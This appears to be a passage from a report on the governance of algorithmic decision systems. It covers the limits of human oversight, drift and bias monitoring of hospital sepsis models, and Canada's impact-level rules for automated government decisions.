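Green mentions a different technique, making people reach a preliminary decision before they see the AI's advice. Experimenters have had some success with it, but it takes longer, and a company that bought the system to save time may not want the delay.

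### How oversight can protect a bad system

Ben Green's main argument is about what happens when a government relies on oversight that doesn't work. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on public-sector algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the term precisely.

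Green argues that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies require. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often departed from risk scores, but mainly to detain people the algorithm had recommended for release. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

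Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight makes a flawed system look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, when sentencing, as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to change some, the court's worries about errors and bias remain. He thinks the court should have examined the score itself more closely.

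Oversight can also shift blame to the person with the least power. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who called the investigation "sloppy" but had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but he holds the companies and the police leadership more responsible because they chose to use the system.

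Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, apply a similar criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use to greenwashing, because a vendor can reassure customers with the phrase without describing what the human does. They recommend asking whether there is evidence that the person affects decisions, which is a good test for any such claim. They go too far when they infer from the 2024 meta-analysis that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. The losses in that analysis were relative to the AI alone, and people gained more from AI when it was better than they were.

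### Green's remedy

Green does not want to remove people and let algorithms run alone. He proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages.

First, an agency must justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, he would ban outright. For others, the role of the algorithm depends on how far it has passed rigorous tests and how much the decision calls for individual judgment:

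| | Little need for individual judgment | Great need for individual judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together must show by experiment that they do so successfully. The agency would test laypeople first, because they are cheaper to recruit, and then the staff who will use the system. It would also need a plan to keep monitoring the staff, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities. Green would presume that oversight doesn't work until there is experimental evidence that it does.

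Second, the public or an elected body must approve the agency's report before the agency can use the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already bars city departments from using surveillance technology without the council's approval.

Amsterdam did some of what Green proposes. It tested its welfare fraud model on real applications and dropped the model when it did hardly better than caseworkers. Green's proposal would have required more evidence before the pilot, including evidence about the investigators who acted on the model's flags. Meeting these requirements would be slow and expensive for a small municipality, and an elected council could still approve a bad system. But the first stage of the proposal would at least give the council test results to consider, whereas under many existing policies it has only an assurance that a human will make the final decision.

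Green criticizes human oversight only in a narrow sense, because he uses the term for judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result. His remedy would count as oversight under the European guidelines, as a form of human-in-command.

He also acknowledges a case in which human oversight worked well. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), an evaluation of its use, found that staff were able to override many of the algorithm's errors.

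### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, respond to Green that the evidence is mixed, since people have caught errors by automated systems in some studies. They argue that an overseer can reliably reduce risks if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her none, and neither does a workplace that routinely ignores her objections.
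- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a suitable response. Explanations may help with this.
- **Self-control:** she can decide freely and carry out her decision. A job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander fails this condition.
- **Fitting intentions:** she actually wants to reduce the risk.

These conditions help explain the Joint Research Centre's results. The professionals could choose either applicant, and they knew that the generic AI took gender and nationality into account. They were less likely to have fitting intentions, because their pay depended on the applicant's performance. Better explanations would do little to change those intentions, but a clear instruction not to follow discriminatory advice might do more.

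Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are together enough to make someone morally responsible. This partly answers Green's worry about blame. An employer that gives a recruiter four seconds per application cannot fairly hold her responsible for what she misses. But they don't establish how often real overseers meet the conditions, and "sufficient" knowledge or power is hard to measure. An employer could claim that its overseers meet the conditions without having tested whether they do.

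A more practical suggestion is to let the overseer concentrate on uncertain cases. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that propose a set of possible answers, built to contain the right one with a chosen probability. The system goes ahead if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. For certain tasks, restricting people to the set made their decisions with the system more accurate. This approach would miss errors the system is confident about, since no person sees those cases.

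In their 2026 framework, Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three ways to achieve this, in order of difficulty. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person finds a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person relies on the AI in the right cases, and at best the two together outperform either alone.

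An overseer can make a system less accurate and still reduce the harm it does. In the loan example, the overseer fixed 50 errors and added 90. If the 50 were refusals that would have led people to lose their homes, and the 90 were short delays, she would still have been worth employing. The pooled experiments mostly can't settle such cases, because researchers compared average performance rather than the harm from different mistakes.

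Gaube and colleagues also make the organisation responsible for much of this. It must assign and train the overseers, give them enough time, and make clear who does what. Research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* supports this emphasis, finding that complex tasks and time pressure may increase overreliance on a system and that making people answer to others for their decisions has reduced automation bias.

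### Official doubts in 2026

Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, had also questioned keeping a human in the loop as a way to govern AI. They suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

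For a bank, this could mean a senior manager is accountable for the error rate of its credit model, whether or not a clerk approves each loan. The manager can retrain the model or stop using it, but an applicant whose payslip the model misread still needs somebody to review his case.

In September the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights listed the limits of human oversight among the problems with existing protections. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee also objects that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Green made the same complaint about managers who blame frontline staff. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm, and it calls for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

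## Hospital risk scores: bias monitoring and drift detection

A manager can answer for a model's error rate only if somebody keeps measuring it after release. Many hospitals use risk scores, which estimate from a patient's record how likely a dangerous event is. Their error rates are hard to measure because patients and treatments change, and staff who act on a score can prevent the event it predicted.

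### The alarm that Michigan switched off

Sepsis occurs when the body damages its own organs in reaction to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software to look for warning signs. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a score for each patient every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold.

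In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital turned off its sepsis alerts. It had admitted its first covid patient three to four weeks earlier, and nurses were reporting too many alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the problem to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. The hospital's mix of patients had changed, which is data drift. The relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis had also changed, presumably because many fevers now came from covid, which is concept drift. One of the paper's co-authors chaired the hospital committee that decided to turn off the alerts.

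The letter gives no figures for the model's accuracy, and a rise in alerts doesn't prove that the alerts were wrong. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts three weeks before and three weeks after the first covid case in each of four health systems, including Michigan's. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts. But the hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts could have been right. Turning the alerts off may still have been sensible, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, and even a correct alert can get in the way when staff are overstretched.

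The case is therefore better evidence of a hospital reacting quickly than of a model losing accuracy. The nurses could raise the problem because a surge in alerts is easy to notice. If the model had instead stopped flagging patients who were developing sepsis, no alert would have drawn the nurses' attention to the failure.

### The model before and after the pandemic

The model had performed poorly at Michigan even before covid. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study also led by Andrew Wong, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%.

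The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. Epic's model got 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported. It missed 67% of sepsis cases even though it triggered alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the patients for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

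A drift test that used 2019 as its reference would have treated this performance as normal, because such a test only detects change. A hospital has to establish that the model works on its own patients before it relies on a drift test.

Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the Michigan team attributed the difference to how each side defined sepsis and its timing, not to an error in Epic's analysis. He considered Epic's definition, which relied on billing codes, too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The model's performance also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss,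 to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across these systems, with the lowest in Michigan, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. The new version still produces many false alarms. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis.

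All four systems used the old version for alerts until they switched, so Michigan must have turned its alerts back on after April 2020. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version and that more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

The definition of sepsis is also still disputed. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, without showing staff the scores. On the same patients, the AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three common definitions of sepsis they used. A hospital that changes its definition could therefore see its accuracy figures jump even though the model and the patients are the same.

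### Drift detection, step by step

A hospital that doesn't want to rely on nurses' complaints can compare its current patients with earlier ones automatically. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Reference window.** The hospital picks a period in which it knows the model worked acceptably, and records how the inputs and scores were distributed.
2. **Live window.** It collects the same information about recent patients, for example those of the past week. A short window reveals a sudden change sooner but contains fewer patients.
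3. **Distance measure.** Software calculates how far the two distributions differ.
4. **Threshold.** The hospital decides in advance how large a difference requires somebody to investigate.
5. **Response.** Staff look for the cause and then repair a data feed, adjust or retrain the model, switch it off, or leave it alone.

The hospital needs to choose its reference window carefully. If it always compares this month with last month, it may miss a slow change because each step is too small to notice. Comparing January with July may lead it to mistake the flu season for drift.

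One common distance measure is the population stability index. Software sorts patients into bins, such as age groups, and calculates

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e),

where e is the expected share of patients in a bin, from the reference window, and a is the actual share, from the live window. Suppose a hospital's patients have become older:

| Age | Expected share (e) | Actual share (a) | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
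|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.0535 |
| 50 to 69 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 and over | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.560 | 0.0839 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.1374 |

The index is about 0.14. When a bin shrinks, both factors are negative, so their product is positive and adds to the total, just as it does when a bin grows. Changes in different bins therefore can't cancel out.

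An index below 0.1 conventionally counts as little change, 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate change, and anything above 0.25 as major change. The shift in ages is moderate, so it would call for an investigation but not an emergency response. These limits are rules of thumb from credit scoring and were not based on how much harm a given amount of drift does to patients.

The thresholds for the drift index can be too lax. The share of patients with an alert more than doubled at the 24 hospitals in the spring of 2020, yet if patients are sorted only into those with an alert and those without, the index is about 0.10, which is barely enough to justify a closer look. Finer bins would give a figure at least as high, but a hospital that relied on the two-bin version might have waited longer than Michigan's nurses did.

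The limits can also be too strict when there are few patients. A hospital that sorts 50 patients into ten bins and compares them with a very large reference group should expect an index of roughly 0.2 by chance alone.

The index doesn't reveal the cause of a change, and the right response depends on the cause. Finlayson and colleagues sort the causes into three groups and suggest checks and remedies for each. Some of their examples are:

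| What changed | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | An update to the records software changes how it defines one of the model's inputs | Correct the link between the records and the model, and retrain if necessary |
| Patients and setting | A city hospital takes over rural practices | Check accuracy for the new patients, and retrain on more inclusive data |
| Behaviour | Hospitals get paid more for sepsis, so doctors record the diagnosis more often | Retrain or adjust the model |

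They split the work between a governance committee, which watches the statistics, and doctors and nurses, who report changes the committee might overlook. A doctor who reports a concern should also hear what came of it. This seems wise, since people who never get an answer are likely to stop reporting.

### Why data drift need not cost accuracy

In the age example, if the model detects 80% of sepsis cases in every age group, it will still detect 80% overall however many older patients arrive. If it detects a larger share of cases in older patients, its overall detection rate will rise as more of them arrive. An index above the threshold is a reason to check accuracy. A hospital that retrained its model after every such result would waste effort and might introduce new errors.

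Even drift over many years can do limited damage. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimates the effect for a sepsis model built on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010. For every 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, the old model would miss one more of the 11 sepsis cases and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89 patients. The drift is still worth correcting, particularly because of the additional missed case.

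The index can also stay at zero while accuracy falls. If the share of patients with a fever is the same as last year, but most of the fevers now come from a virus, the model's inputs look unchanged and its alerts are wrong more often. To detect this kind of concept drift, a hospital has to compare predictions with what happened to the patients.

### When the alarm changes the outcome

Sepsis outcomes are available fairly soon, so Dutta and colleagues could calculate the model's accuracy for every week of their study, which covered about five and a half months of 2024. They found no drift. A hospital that uses a score for the risk of cancer within five years must wait five years for a full set of outcomes, and the model may have been wrong for most of that time.

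*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes how treatment can make a useful model appear wrong. For example, a nurse sees an alert, a doctor gives antibiotics early, and the patient never develops sepsis. The alert then looks like a false alarm in the records, so the model seems less accurate as it helps to prevent more harm.

The same effect can hide a real decline, as in this invented example:

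| | At launch | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert | 100 | 100 |
| Those who would develop sepsis without early treatment | 50 | 40 |
| Cases that early treatment prevents | 20 | 10 |
| Cases of sepsis in the records | 30 | 30 |

The model has become worse, with 40 of its 100 alerts now justified, down from 50. The staff have also grown tired of alerts and respond more slowly, so they prevent fewer cases. A prevented case makes a justified alert look false, so the two changes offset each other. The hospital sees 30 correct alerts both times and concludes that nothing has changed.

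Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Common definitions of sepsis depend partly on whether doctors ordered antibiotics and tested blood or other body fluids for infection. If an alert prompts those orders, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues warn in their 2026 validation that this may have inflated the accuracy of the second version. They were somewhat reassured that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals introduced that version.

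The worst case is a prediction that causes the outcome it predicts. If a model gives a patient a poor chance of survival, doctors may withhold aggressive treatment, and if the patient then dies, the prediction looks correct in the records. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients in this way and still have a good AUC. It also argues that a lower AUC after launch is sometimes a good sign, because a model that helps patients can make their outcomes harder to predict. In that case, a hospital that abandoned the model because its AUC fell would make care worse.

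One remedy is to hide the score for some randomly chosen patients and measure the model's accuracy on them. This works, but it may deprive those patients of useful warnings. Patients would have lost little with a model as weak as the first Epic version was at Michigan, but the practice becomes hard to justify as evidence of a model's benefit grows. A hospital could instead track deaths and complications directly, although these may also fall for other reasons, such as a better antibiotic.

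A less intrusive method is to count only the predictions the model made before doctors acted. Doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues dropped every prediction made after the first such order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 under one definition. Some of the model's apparent performance may come from signs doctors had already noticed.

### Bias monitoring

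To see how much an overall accuracy figure can hide, take 1,000 sepsis cases, of which 100 are in one group of patients, and suppose the model at first detects 80% of cases in every group. Later its detection rate falls to 60% in the small group and stays at 80% for everyone else:

| | Cases | Detected at first | Detected later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| All other patients | 900 | 720 | 720 |
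| Total | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 780 (78%) |

The overall rate falls by two percentage points, a drop few hospitals would investigate, but missed cases in the small group double from 20 to 40.

Small numbers of cases make it difficult to monitor each group separately. In the 2026 validation's four months of Michigan data, patients developed sepsis during 1,345 visits, but only 32 of these were by Asian patients and 45 by Hispanic patients. With 32 cases and a true detection rate of 80%, chance alone could easily move the measured rate 14 percentage points in either direction. A hospital could wait for more cases, but patients might come to harm in the meantime. It could pool its figures with those of other hospitals, but the model may work well in one hospital and badly in another. It could also merge several minorities into one group, but this may hide a problem that affects only one of them.

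Checking more groups produces more false alarms. If a hospital tests 20 groups every month and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each test, it should expect about one false alarm a month. A sensible policy is to respond to a single bad month by reading the records of the patients the model missed, and to change the model only if the gap persists or the records show a cause.

The hospital must also decide which measure should be equal. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, list several candidates and note that the AI Act doesn't prescribe any of them. The choice matters because the measures can conflict even when the model treats both groups alike in one respect. Here sepsis is twice as common in group A as in group B:

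| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sepsis cases | 100 | 50 |
| Cases detected (80%) | 80 | 40 |
| False alarms (10% of patients without sepsis) | 90 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 47% | 30% |

The model detects the same share of cases in both groups and raises false alarms at the same rate. But an alarm is much less reliable for group B, so nurses might learn to take those patients' alarms less seriously. The hospital could make alarms equally reliable only by letting the detection rate, the false alarm rate or both differ between the groups. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that no imperfect model can equalise all three when the condition is more common in one group. Amsterdam had the same difficulty with its welfare model, Smart Check, where which group fared worse depended on the measure.

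For sepsis, the detection rate is arguably the most important rate to equalize across patient groups, because a missed case can be fatal, while a false alarm usually takes a few minutes of a nurse's time. This argument weakens as false alarms multiply, since tired staff also miss real cases. In a welfare office, where a false alarm leads to an investigation, equal false alarm rates would matter more.

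Wong and colleagues compared groups in 2026 and found that the second version's performance closely followed how common sepsis was in each group, with no major sign that age, sex, race or ethnicity made an independent difference. However, their method could count only patients whom doctors eventually treated. If doctors at a hospital tended to overlook sepsis in Black patients, those cases would be missing from the data, and the model's failure to detect them would not be counted as an error.

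### Bias that was there from the start

The best-known case of bias in a hospital score involved no drift. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and the health systems used high predicted costs as a sign of great need.

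Cost was a poor substitute for need, because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatically qualifying for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. They made up 17.7% of patients above the cutoff, and the researchers calculated that this share would have been 46.5% if the scores had reflected health equally well for both groups.

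A hospital could have run every drift test in its handbook without finding the bias, because its patients and the relation between their records and their costs changed little from year to year. Comparing accuracy between groups would not have revealed the bias either if the hospital measured accuracy in dollars, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with how ill the patients were, which the algorithm was not designed to predict.

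Retraining the algorithm on newer cost data, the usual response to drift, would have reproduced the bias. The researchers instead worked with the developer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. This reduced the excess of chronic illness among Black patients with the same score as White patients by 84%.

### What NIST, GAO and the FDA ask for

Three American agencies have written rules or guidance on monitoring, but none requires every hospital to test its models for drift and bias.

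NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) keeps fairness separate from reliability and divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation monitors how the system behaves in use and separately evaluates fairness and bias. Under "manage", it needs a monitoring plan that covers user feedback, appeals, overrides and the system's retirement. It should also make somebody responsible for deactivating a system whose results don't fit its intended use, which is roughly what the committee at Michigan did. The framework doesn't specify a distance measure, threshold or monitoring frequency.

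Version 1.0 is still the current text, but NIST is revising it. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects. An item on harmful bias may not count as such a reference, so it is unclear from the instruction whether NIST will keep the separate entry for fairness.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written by NIST staff, also shows how immature the field is. The paper draws on three workshops and 87 papers and focuses mostly on generative AI. It lists drift detection as a challenge and how often to monitor as an open question. It sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Bias is not a separate category, although a hospital could look for it under several of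 these.

GAO published its AI accountability framework in 2021 for federal agencies and their auditors, and it is still in use. Harris (2025), in *Veterans Affairs*, recommended it to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for American veterans and reported 229 uses of AI in 2024, up from 40 the year before. The framework contains 31 practices under four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring. The monitoring practices include tracking inputs, outputs and performance, and reassessing whether the system is still useful when laws, goals or surroundings change.

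GAO's framework is more specific than NIST's about drift. GAO asks agencies to establish how much drift is acceptable, so an auditor can request the figure and check whether the agency acted when drift exceeded it. The framework covers bias under data and performance, but has no separate practice for it under monitoring. An agency could follow the framework closely, check for bias before launch, and then track only overall accuracy.

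The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has legal power over medical devices, including some software. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before it makes a significant change to a device, which could discourage it from retraining a model that has drifted. In December 2022, Congress created a way around this, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

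- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the data it will use and the results the new version must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking authorisation again. For example, the maker of a sepsis alarm might plan to retrain it on each hospital's patients every year and release the new version only if it detects at least as many cases as the old one, overall and in each large group of patients. A change outside the plan may still need its own authorisation.

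These plans work well for fixing a drifting model but do less to ensure that anyone notices the drift. A manufacturer that never intends to update its model doesn't need a plan. It must still report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and the FDA can attach further conditions to particular devices. But when a model slowly gets worse for one group, each missed case may look like bad luck to the doctor, and nobody files a report.

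Many hospital models have also been in use without FDA clearance. Bayesian Health announced that its product was the first continuous AI sepsis monitor the FDA had cleared (Health IT Outcomes, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, May 2026). By then hospitals had been relying on Epic's model, which recalculates its scores around the clock, for about eight years.

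### Is bias a failure of robustness?

If robustness means behaving as intended when conditions change, the model whose detection rate fell from 80% to 60% in one group has a robustness problem. Finlayson and colleagues implicitly take this view. Their examples of dataset shift include a model that performs worse on underrepresented racial or ethnic groups because its developers trained it mostly on white patients.

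Hospitals have practical reasons to treat bias checks as part of monitoring accuracy. Checking for drift and for bias requires the same records, and the same committee can review both. Engineers already have a routine for loss of accuracy, with thresholds and deadlines, whereas a complaint about fairness may go to an ethics board that has no power over the software. A hospital that treats subgroup checks as part of accuracy can also defend them when fairness is politically out of favour, as it has been in Washington since 2025, because an administration is unlikely to object to a sepsis alarm that works for all patients.

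The opposing argument is that a hospital that checks for bias only by looking for instability will miss stable bias, which includes most of the bias a model learns from long-standing inequality. The cost algorithm and the Finnish credit score, for example, both worked consistently as intended and were unfair throughout.

The two goals can conflict. Suppose the sepsis model's detection rate falls to 60% for everyone. The gap between the groups has closed, so the model is now fair by a simple test of equality, but it is less robust and worse for most patients. Adding a new data source might instead raise detection to 90% for most patients and leave the small group at 80%. Nobody is worse off, but there is now a gap. Engineers can measure it, but the hospital has to decide whether it is acceptable while it looks for something better, and collecting more data won't settle that question.

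Somebody has to decide what "fair" requires, whether the score should reflect cost or illness, and which errors matter most. A defender of the robustness view could say that designers should intend the system to be fair, so that any unfairness counts as a failure to work as intended. Somebody would still have to make these decisions, and calling the result a technical specification makes it easier for the people who write it to do so without asking the patients.

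The remedies also differ. A hospital responds to a technical failure by repairing the model, but after an injustice it may also owe something to the people it passed over, such as a new assessment for the patients whom the cost algorithm kept out of the programme.

It is therefore reasonable to treat measuring bias as part of robustness, but not judging it. The EU AI Act comes fairly close to this division, since Article 15 addresses bias only when it comes from feedback loops, and the rules on data cover most other bias. In a hospital, the weekly accuracy report could show results for each group, while a board that includes patients decides beforehand which outcome the model should predict and how large a gap between groups is too large.

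## Canadian and US rules for government decisions

When they use AI to make decisions about people, federal departments in Canada and the United States have less freedom than hospitals, which can mostly decide for themselves how closely to monitor a risk score. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound departments since April 2020, and its American counterpart is a 2025 memo called M-25-21. Both are instructions from the centre of government to its departments, not statutes, and departments largely assess their own systems under both.

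### The duty to give reasons

The Canadian directive builds on administrative law, the law on how officials may use their powers. Under the duty of procedural fairness, a person affected by an official decision must have a chance to put their case to someone impartial. In *Baker v. Canada* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that fairness sometimes also requires written reasons, particularly when the decision is very important to the person. Mavis Baker, a Jamaican citizen, had lived in Canada for 11 years when the government ordered her deportation, and immigration officials later refused to let her apply for permanent residence from inside the country. An officer's notes served as the reasons and gave her much of her evidence for challenging the refusal. Their remarks about her mental illness and her children gave an impression of bias, so the Court ordered a new decision by a different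 officer.

A Canadian court can set aside a decision because the reasons are inadequate, whereas ethics guidance justifies explanation by appealing to legitimacy. Under the definition in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the degree of procedural fairness the law requires increases with the significance of a decision and its effect on rights and interests. A refused tourist can therefore usually expect shorter reasons than someone facing deportation. The directive applies the same idea to software through its four impact levels.

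### The assessment and the four levels

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 federal institutions. It applies to any system that makes or supports a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, even if the system is simple or an officer makes the final decision. It doesn't apply to software that only carries out a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18. It also excludes national security systems and the Canada Revenue Agency. The agency's exclusion is a large omission because it makes decisions about nearly every adult in Canada.

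Before launching a system, a department must complete and publish an impact assessment. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, on matters such as the data, the people affected and whether the decision is reversible. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. The score, as a percentage, determines the level. These were the main requirements in the directive's 2023 text:

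| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Explanation | General, published | Also given to the person with any refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human | A human |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
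| Analysis of effects by gender and other characteristics | Not required | Required | Required | Required |
| Bias tests before launch, then outcome monitoring | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Special approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists the amendments' aims as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The current guides keep the four levels and the same minimum numbers of experts, and still require every department to test its system and monitor outcomes.

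The 2023 text required monitoring "on a scheduled basis" but did not set an interval, a measure of fairness or a limit on how far results may differ between groups. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that departments also record complaints and human overrides and use them to correct problems. These records could show whether officers overrule the software mainly for certain nationalities.

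### Sorting visa applications

Suppose the immigration department wants software to sort visitor visa applications. The software would approve the most straightforward ones and send the rest to officers, and only officers could refuse an application. The directive would apply because the software would make some decisions itself and influence how officers handle the others.

If the department's answers come to 95 of the 169 risk points, the score is 56% and the system is at Level III. But a department that earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score. With 62 mitigation points, the 95 falls to about 81, or 48%, and the system drops to Level II, where the software may approve visas alone. If the department earns only 61, perhaps because of weaker record-keeping, it gets no deduction and the system stays at Level III, where the software may not approve visas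 alone.

At Level II, it may. Under the 2023 text, moving up to Level III would mean that:

- an officer makes the final decision on every application, including the easy approvals;
- the head of the department approves the system before launch;
- the department publishes a plain-language description of the system in addition to notifying applicants;
- staff complete training courses;
- the department has a plan for when the system is unavailable.

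The minimum of one expert reviewer and the duty to explain refusals would stay the same. Requiring an officer for every approval would slow the process.

The duty to explain individual decisions also doesn't cover harm caused by delay. If the software sends a visa applicant to the slow queue, she may get her visa too late for a wedding she wanted to attend. Because nobody refused her the visa, she is entitled only to the general published explanation. If the software wrongly delays applicants from some countries more often than others, the department has to find the problem through its bias tests and monitoring.

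### Checking the department's own answers

A department that scores its own system has an obvious interest in a low level. Under the questionnaire's instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score, which makes this problem worse. The instruction is cautious for questions about mitigation, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on questions about risk, a department that hasn't investigated a danger can score lower than one that has investigated and found it.

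Expert review is the main check on a department's assessment of its automated decision system. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells reviewers to start by comparing the department's answers with the evidence and confirming the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should pause the review until the department has addressed them. Reviewers normally need at least five years of relevant experience and must disclose conflicts of interest. The guide also advises departments to choose reviewers from outside the department.

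The department still picks the reviewers and may pay them. It can reject their recommendations if it gives reasons, and in some circumstances it can publish a summary instead of the full review. The larger gap is at Level I, which requires no review. If a department wrongly scores its system at 25%, the experts who might have noticed the mistake don't review it.

The Secretariat oversees compliance, and departments that ignore the directive can face measures under the Financial Administration Act. Publication also lets outsiders read the answers, although some are not very informative. In its assessment of a machine-learning model for managing employment insurance work, the Government of Canada had to describe how it would keep the system to its stated purpose. The answer began with an assurance that the department had deployed the model in strict compliance with the Secretariat's guidelines,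 which may be true but doesn't show what the department tested.

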